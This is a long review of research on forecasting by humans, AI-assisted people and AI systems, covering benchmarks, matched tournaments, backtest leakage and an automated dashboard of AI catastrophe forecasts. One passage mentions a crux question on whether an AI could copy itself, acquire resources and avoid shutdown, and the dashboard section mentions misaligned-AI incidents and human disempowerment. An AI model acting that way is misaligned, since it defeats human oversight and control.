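*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that, among 743 of the project's participants, better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) summarises research that ranks past accuracy as the best predictor of skill, followed by closeness to the consensus, then habits such as frequent updating, then intelligence and personality, and finally tests of expertise.

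That ranking raises doubts about panels like LEAP, which chose its experts for their knowledge. However, prior knowledge may matter more for forecasting machine learning than for forecasting elections, because a careful reader can probably learn enough about an election in an afternoon to forecast it well.

### Combining answers

Researchers can measure the effect of combining forecasts without random assignment, because they can apply several formulas to the same answers. In the XPT, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's. The Good Judgment Project's best formula gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, then extremized the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that weighting people by their track records can improve accuracy substantially, but that nobody has worked out how to do this for long-range questions.

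### From geopolitics to AI

The Good Judgment Project's trials were about geopolitics, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The advice to extend trends probably carries over well, but starting from the frequency of similar past events may not, because it's often unclear which past events are relevant to a new AI system.

Good forecasting habits can lead to worse forecasts, as they did on one of the project's questions, which asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical frequency, and lowered their estimates as months passed without a deadly confrontation. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

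Across 199 varied questions, such losses are small compared with the gains. But AI questions often depend on the same few developments, so one surprise can affect many of them. In the XPT, the superforecasters had excelled in other subjects, but they gave lower probabilities than the experts did to the AI results that occurred.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could improve ordinary people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 participants recruited online predicted six quantities for the end of December, including the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean.

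The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, which was one of the best models at the time, and had no internet access. The researchers instructed one of these to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group's assistant used an older, weaker model and had instructions not to forecast. All participants had to consult their assistant at least once.

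| Average error, in standard deviations of the control group | All six questions | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, "superforecaster" | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, deliberately biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant reduced errors by 24% and the biased one by 28%. The biased assistant's result is surprising because its own forecasts were very inaccurate when the researchers questioned it directly. For example, its figure for migrants was nearly six times the true one.

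Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler possibility is that many participants had no idea how large these quantities were, so even a poor estimate kept them from guessing wildly.

A question about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, had a large effect on the comparison between the assistants. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price. Users of the biased assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. That ordering makes more sense, but the researchers excluded the question only after seeing the data.

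More and less skilled forecasters gained equally, but the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers measured skill with only three short questions, and in the control group the half rated more skilled was not significantly more accurate on the main questions.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show that an assistant is better than none. Only one question was about AI, and it was about the number of research papers. The good assistant more than halved the error on that question, which is encouraging but doesn't test whether it improves forecasts of AI capabilities.

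### Does the person still help?

AI systems forecast much better now than in 2023, so it also matters whether a person with an AI forecasts better than the AI alone. Schoenegger and colleagues warned that people's contribution might not last. They note that human chess players could improve on a computer's play for about ten years, until the computers became too strong.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot with newer models. Teams of three discussed Polymarket questions about economics, business and international relations, and each member then gave a forecast. Some teams had access to one of four AI models and others had none. The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147. Averaging Ming's results for the 42 people with AI gives about 0.136, only slightly better. The AI models scored 0.055 on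 their own, and the market 0.035.

Ming argues that the average hides three kinds of user:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The people who reasoned with the AI beat all four models and nearly matched the market. Those who used it to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. But Ming sorted people into these groups after watching them work, so their way of using the AI may not have caused the differences. The nine successful users also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning ability. Ming is preparing a larger trial that will try to assign people to different ways of working. For now, the safest conclusion from the pilot is that people given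 a good AI forecaster will not necessarily forecast as well as it does.

### Averaging people and machines

Researchers can also collect human and AI forecasts separately and then combine them. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a method for yes-or-no judgements. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

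hm + h[h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m]

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where they disagree and the second person chooses correctly. If people are right 70% of the time, the results are:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Majority of three people | Person and AI, with a second person if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 75% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
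| 90% | 78.4% | 86.8% |

Combining human and AI judgements beats both the AI alone and the human majority only when the AI is slightly better than a single person. When the AI is far better, people's votes make the result worse. If people and the AI tend to make the same errors, the combination helps over an even narrower range of AI accuracy. Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a human majority and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements.

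Other studies have had mixed results. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* describes a system that combined the forecasts of 1,085 users with those of statistical models that predate chatbots. Schoenegger and colleagues report that the system beat a human-only baseline.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from combining forecasts in a tournament about the success of new ventures. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave worse predictions than the model alone, and so did every larger group the researchers tried. However, they identified the best model after the results were in. Averaging forecasts might still have helped someone who had to choose among the 20 models beforehand.

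*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared prediction markets made up of human traders, AI traders or both. The markets forecast whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Mixed markets had the lowest errors in sociology and political science, but human-only markets did best in psychology. The numbers were small, and in one field the AI market led the mixed one by three correct predictions to two.

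If many forecasters consult similar AI models, human forecasts could become less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that AI models make correlated errors, but no clear sign that these errors had spread to Metaculus users. Those users are experienced and careful, so AI models may influence other people more easily.

### A structured argument about AI risk

The XPT's months of debate changed few minds, possibly in part because of its format. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive discussion with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Each participant spent dozens of hours on it.

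According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The study had no comparison group, but lack of time or attention now seems an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

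Participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. One was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. This is partly because the sceptics started so low. A sceptic whose forecast rose tenfold from 0.12% would still be at only 1.2%.

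80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that the groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon AI could do such harm, and events before 2030 will not settle that.

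### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method the XPT later used for its long-run questions. In the basic design, two teams work separately, and each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully can best predict that team's median by doing the same.

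Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can win the prize without careful research. For example, they could all answer "zero" to a question about deaths from future pandemics. Karger and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that this stops working if at least one person is certain to do the research and the others know it.

A randomized experiment in June 2021 also tested the method. In it, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. One group could win prizes for matching the outcomes, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery that didn't depend on accuracy.

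| Median error score (lower is better) | Central forecasts | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for central forecasts but slightly worse for full ranges. Both produced better forecasts than offering no reward. The superforecasters did best on central forecasts, but they also spent about three times as long on the survey.

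The experiment was a favourable test of reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters on the panel could win prizes for matching the outcomes, which gave participants good reason to expect the panel's answers to be near the truth. On a question about 2100, the panel could not be rewarded in this way because the outcome would not yet be known.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for hiding what they believe. In the researchers' model, a forecaster who reports f, when her own best estimate is t and she expects the others to say m, loses

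α(f − t)² + π(f − m)²

where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best report is (αt + πm)/(α + π). Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% but expects the other team to say 5%. If she cares equally about truth and the prize, she should report 17.5%, and if she cares only about the prize, 5%. The researchers assume that forecasters' information is unbiased, so on average t and m agree. In a dispute like the one about AI risk, they may be far apart.

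A second study, in August 2020, suggests that separate teams of forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect U.S. deaths from COVID-19, assuming that the government adopted each policy immediately and nothing else changed. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of their judgments, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but cast doubt on their ranking of stay-at-home orders as the most effective single policy.

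Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The U.S. recorded nearly 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Reciprocal scoring would have penalized anyone who correctly forecast the total for 2020, because the other team expected far fewer deaths.

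## AI systems as forecasters of world events

In 2024, AI forecasters still made elementary mistakes. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* describes a tournament in which some events divided into two cases whose probabilities should have added up to the probability of the whole event. The best bots' totals were too high by 24% on average, compared with 2% for professional forecasters. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months. Researchers and forecasting companies still disagree about how close AI systems and people are in accuracy, partly because each test uses a different group of people and different conditions.

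### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program, which developers call a scaffold or harness, that makes the model research a question before it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a forecaster built by the startup FutureSearch. The question was how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each investigate part of a question. After five minutes it answered 7%.

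The explanation split the event into conditions that must all hold. Treatments must work against more than 200 viruses, pass clinical trials and become widely used, and someone must be able to measure the fall in infections. Splitting a question this way tends to produce low probabilities. If four independent conditions each have a 50% chance, all four will hold about 6% of the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines a similar procedure for Cassi AI's system, Cassi. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters out anything irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

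*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater and measures what each step contributes. Ten agents research every question independently. Each chooses its own searches and can follow up on what it finds, which worked better than a fixed set of three queries. Search matters most for recent news, because a language model's training data stops at a certain date. In a live test on 64 prediction-market questions, the system's Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is far worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

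Once the model has the evidence, it has to turn it into a probability. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus requires them to first write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and reminds them that the world usually changes slowly. Calculating base rates explicitly also seems to help. In a survey of bot developers in autumn 2025, 40% of the 15 most successful said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of prizewinners, according to a review of AI forecasting by Metaculus (2026).

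The same model can give quite different answers on different runs, because in some it misses an important article or fixes on the wrong base rate. Averaging ten runs removes much of this noise. Alur and colleagues tried having another model read the ten forecasts and choose a number, but this was less accurate than the plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The version that worked had a supervising model identify what the ten runs disagreed about and search for facts that could settle it. The supervising model's answer replaced the average only when it was highly confident.

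The last step corrects forecasts that are too close to 50%. Language models often give 60% when the evidence supports 85%, so the system extremizes its forecasts by multiplying the log odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues took this multiplier from earlier research to avoid tuning it to the test questions.

| Version of the AIA Forecaster | Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions |
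|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one run | 0.1182 |
| Search, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervising model added | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, with extremizing | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

The system moved ahead of the superforecasters only at the final step, when the researchers extremized its forecasts. For a fair comparison, they also extremized the superforecasters' forecasts, and the system still came out ahead. The difference is too small to be statistically significant.

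The scaffold, the program around the model, has become more important over time. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that used one prompt and OpenAI's o3 model finished second of 96 in Metaculus's bot tournament. In spring 2026, the best simple bot finished 18th of 173. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. It found that prizewinners' bots made around 28 model calls per question, while the others made 7, though developers who pay for more calls may also be more careful.

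Ordinary programming errors can undo all of this. One strong bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. Some bots have mistaken an open question for a resolved one and submitted a near-certain forecast. Limiting forecasts to a range such as 3% to 97% partly protects against these errors and only slightly lowers the score when the bot is right.

### When the answer leaks

The scores in the table come from backtesting, which means asking a system about past events while trying to keep the outcomes from it. Human forecasters can't be tested this way on events they remember. Backtesting is popular because developers can change an instruction and rerun a thousand old questions without waiting months for new ones to resolve.

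When AI forecasters are tested on past questions, it is hard to keep them from seeing the answers. A question written in 2023 about the 2024 U.S. election can't test the forecasting ability of a model trained in 2025, and research that Metaculus cites found that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not work. Search can also leak answers. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A system that is supposed to be forecasting from July might search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article that reports the December price. Search services can exclude articles by date, but websites often update old pages, and the dates on them are unreliable.

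Alur and colleagues used a language model to look for leaks in the AIA Forecaster's search results, then checked 502 of the model's decisions by hand. They found 25 real leaks, nine of which the model had missed. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked something, but a system with ten agents may read many results for each question. If it read 30 and leaks were independent, there would be a 39% chance of at least one leak.

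Their other checks are more reassuring. Removing everything the model flagged changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every heavily flagged question raised it only to 0.1166. Leaks probably don't explain the system's good result, although neither check could remove leaks the model missed.

The evidence is weaker for an earlier claim that AI had beaten the human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions. The AI scored better than the crowd (0.0934 against 0.0952) only after its developers rescaled its forecasts. They did not rescale the crowd's forecasts, and an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

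In a live test, the system forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer cannot leak into its forecast. The AIA Forecaster scored slightly better than market prices in a live test on 64 markets (0.100 against 0.111, where lower is better), but 64 questions are too few to establish a difference. It scored worse than market prices on a backtest of 1,610 questions from 322 actively traded markets (0.126 against 0.111). A weighted average of the AI's forecast (one-third) and the market price (two-thirds) scored 0.106 on the backtest, better than either alone, so the AI's forecasts contained some information that prices lacked.

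### ForecastBench and its human reference

ForecastBench is a live test with 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as prices, conflicts and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND's former platform. The human reference data is much smaller. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters forecast once, on July 21, 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved.

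AI systems entering now answer newer questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. For a market question, the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)²

where f is the forecast, o the outcome, and m the market price on the day forecasts are due. The result is negative if the forecaster beats the market. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so the difficulty has to come from a statistical model of how well forecasters do on each one.

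The adjustment assumes that an equally skilled forecaster would beat the market by the same amount on any set of questions. Dominus found that this isn't quite true, because forecasters do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%. Correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. Markets may also have changed since 2024, which is a harder problem. If prices have become more accurate, today's AI systems are being compared with a better benchmark than the superforecasters were.

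The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first in the overall table, which de Neufville reproduces, but Cassi was close behind. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large in the superforecasters' favour would appear by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These systems may well be somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters, since failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

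Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. On a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute had predicted the timing fairly well in October 2025 by extending a simple trend line of past improvement, which projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

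The institute announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, new dataset questions, and questions that require a full range of values instead of a single probability.

### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first criticizes the human baseline. The superforecasters worked mostly alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. Good Judgment expects another round with the same design to have the same flaw. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Good Judgment Project's trials support its point about teamwork. A 10% better Brier score on market questions would be enough to put the superforecasters back ahead of Cassi on those questions. However, the ForecastBench baseline is already a median of about eight people per question, which captures some of what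 a team would add.

Dominus also objects to the questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement than dataset questions because they often concern unusual events. But its examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A database helps a great deal with both, which gives machines an advantage. Dominus adds that half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider their outcomes nearly certain.

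The most serious doubt about ForecastBench scores is that a system could score well by repeating the market price with small changes. The benchmark gives entrants the price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and the institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated that strategy's score. ForecastBench reports results on an index where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores about 50.

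| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The basic models would have done better by copying the market price they were given. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying would have. Cassi scored well above that level, so copying cannot explain its result. The superforecasters also had the market price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

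The AIA Forecaster provides a separate check on whether AI systems only copy market prices, because its developers could withhold prices and block prediction-market websites. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, it scored 0.085 without prices and 0.075 with them, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). This was a backtest, but it suggests that a good system can add information beyond the market price.

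Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on U.S. interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, giving a rate cut a 100% probability when the market was in the low 90s. Their advantage on that decision was small, less than 0.01 in Brier score, though Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

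With so many entrants, some will also look good by luck. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price the entrants had seen. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and only Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better. Among the 90 or so entries that might be as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by chance alone. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the market.

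Dominus nevertheless gives some weight to both results, because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its reference in 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for a high score to which many of the same forecasts contributed. Cassi's results on questions that resolve after July 2026 would be a fairer test.

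### Matched comparisons with professionals

FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, avoids several of these problems because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters forecast 99 of them. Metaculus chooses these professionals for their accuracy on the site and their clear explanations. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

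The organisers compare the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. They choose those ten by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot that was merely lucky in qualifying has no advantage in the comparison. If an event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

and if it does not happen, the same formula applies to the probabilities of "no". Suppose the professionals say 70%, the bots say 60%, and 70% is correct. The bots lose 15 points when the event happens and gain 29 when it does not, for an average of −2.2. If the bots said 39% instead, they would average about −20.

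| Season | Average score of the top-ten bot team | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots seem to have got worse in early 2025, possibly because the questions changed. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus says that professionals tend to have a larger lead on the numerical and multiple-choice questions it added later. Question type cannot explain the bots' improvement in 2026, because more than a third of the spring questions were still numerical or multiple-choice.

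*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published on September 2, reports a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result. This is entirely above the interval for the second quarter of 2025, which ran from −28.63 to −11.41, so the improvement is almost certainly real. It also weakens one of Good Judgment's arguments against parity. In July, the company cited the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments, but the bots had already closed most of that gap.

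Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' remaining lead of 0.26 points was far from significant (p = 0.935), and that the change since spring was not significant either. Individual professionals kept more of an edge, with four of the ten beating every bot in summer and professionals taking six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. These rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does.

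Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, because taking the median forecast improves accuracy little when many of the bots are weak and make similar mistakes. Anyone who judged AI forecasting by the average bot would therefore still conclude that professionals are far ahead.

Each FutureEval season has only about 100 shared questions, nearly all of which resolve within months. The professionals may also use AI in their research, and de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes that top forecasters already do. The comparison may therefore be between bots and people using AI, which would make the small gap more impressive.

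### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to everyone, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The winning system beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

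A cup ranking can differ greatly from a matched comparison because the cup adds up points across questions and rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for longer. This favours anyone who forecasts everything early and keeps updating, which bots can do without losing motivation or taking breaks. A forecaster who earns 5 points on each of 50 questions finishes ahead of one who earns 8 points on each of 25.

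Most human entrants also drop out or answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 cup, a simple Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that a bot ranked 25th of 617 in the cup in early 2025, in the same season that professionals beat the best bot team by 17.7 points.

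The people in the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters available, and they compete alone, while the professionals' combined forecast benefits from averaging. First place among hundreds of entrants also requires some luck. De Neufville compares the cup results to exhibition matches, although Preseen came third in the spring cup. The summer win is still consistent with the matched comparison from the same season, which found almost no gap.

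Some developers offer trading profits as evidence instead. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. If prices were fair, a trader with no skill would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. Luck would be a poor explanation if the trader had been chosen in advance, but reporters found this one by looking at the winners. Nobody has published the results of everyone who tried to trade with an AI forecaster.

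### Cheaper and faster forecasts

AI systems' advantage over human forecasters in cost and speed is much larger than any difference in accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one from FutureSearch's AI costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. More specialised services probably cost more.

The speed of AI systems also makes more research practical. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also lists persistent weaknesses, including an inability to read some web pages, overconfidence in their reasoning, and mistakes with probability.

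A government could now afford to update hundreds of forecasts every day, or to compare the likely results of many policies. But tests so far provide little evidence of how accurate AI systems are at the second task. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute, who were preparing a new test, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

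AI forecasts several years ahead are also largely untested, because good AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage at that range. This is hard to check by backtesting, because the model's training data would have to end before the years being forecast, and models that old are much weaker than current ones.

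## AI systems forecasting AI

The tests in which AI systems forecast as well as skilled people mostly use questions about elections, prices, wars and sport. People with excellent records on such questions did worse on questions about AI in the XPT, so an AI system's good general score may be a poor guide to how well it forecasts AI.

### The few scores so far

Few published results show how well AI systems forecast AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September. A 5% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

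*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) collected several models' forecasts of benchmark scores after April 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, the starting score with tools was 64.7%. GPT-5.4, the most optimistic model, forecast 82% for October 2027. A straight line between those figures passes through about 71% in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2%. Even this forecast is therefore running slightly low, though it has almost a year to go.

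AI forecasters have such a short track record that users can easily dismiss forecasts they dislike. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two of them for the probability of a U.S.-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement is putting money into such a treaty, remained hopeful, arguing that the question was unlike anything the systems had been tested on, though he admitted that this was "a bad look".

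### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe. Automation is appealing partly because it costs less than convening experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) points out that a risk model can have hundreds of interdependent parameters, far too many to convene an expert panel for each.

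The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) collects forecasts from four AI models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), these are the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cotra forecast for 2026, with only one model taken from each family. At launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

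A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and AI has to be the "proximate cause" for it to count as AI-caused. The horizons run from six months to 2100. The models gave these forecasts on September 10:

| Period | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Average yearly chance of an AI-caused one since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
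| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

The last column is a calculation from the first. It implies that the yearly risk peaks somewhere between 2031 and 2050 and then halves.

LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions a few months earlier, gave a median probability of 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 4.2% for one from any cause. The difference leaves about 2.2% for causes other than AI, such as war, disease and asteroids, compared with 2.5% for AIRO, though this is a rough estimate because medians don't subtract exactly. The disagreement between the models and the experts is therefore almost entirely about the risk from AI.

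The models also disagree with each other. For 2050, Opus 5 was the outlier at 1.5%, while GPT-6 Astra gave the highest forecast, 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must average 6%, which puts both between 4.5% and 7.5%.

The dashboard's median can change over time because a new release pushes an older model out of the top four. Suppose the middle two forecasts are both 6%, and a model that gives 1.5% replaces GPT-6 Astra. The median drops to 3.75% without any news about the world. The dashboard also reports each model's forecasts separately, and these are better for identifying trends.

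AIRO also covers smaller harms, including cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and incidents caused by misaligned AI, and the chance that AI enables the disempowerment of humanity. The thresholds for incidents are based on cumulative harm, and illness or economic damage can count in place of deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, equivalent to $2.2 million per death, so a wave of cybercrime could pass it without killing anyone.

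### What a factor of 1.42 means

AIRO also links risk to the pace of AI progress. Each model first forecasts what the best score on the capabilities index will be in six months. It then forecasts the risks again, given a particular score above or below its median forecast.

In September, the median forecast score for March 10, 2027 was 176. When each model's forecast was then conditioned on its own 75th-percentile score, the ensemble's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

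An overall forecast is an average of conditional ones, so if the forecast for high index scores is above the overall figure, the forecast for lower scores must be below it. If the risk never decreases as the index rises, the risk in the top quarter of outcomes averages at least 1.42 times the overall risk, so that quarter contributes at least 0.25 × 1.42 = 0.355 of the total. The other three-quarters contribute at most 0.645, so their risk averages at most 0.645/0.75 = 0.86 times the overall figure, or about 0.40%. If a model raised its forecast for fast progress but left it at 0.47% for all other outcomes, its forecasts would be inconsistent.

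The factor is easy to overinterpret because each model uses its own 75th percentile, so the four are not assuming the same score. A high score would also be evidence about the pace of AI generally rather than a separate cause of danger. AIRO's condition is mild, since it is only one fairly good half-year. LEAP's experts gave a risk about twelve times as high for rapid progress as for slow, but they were comparing two very different scenarios for 2030.

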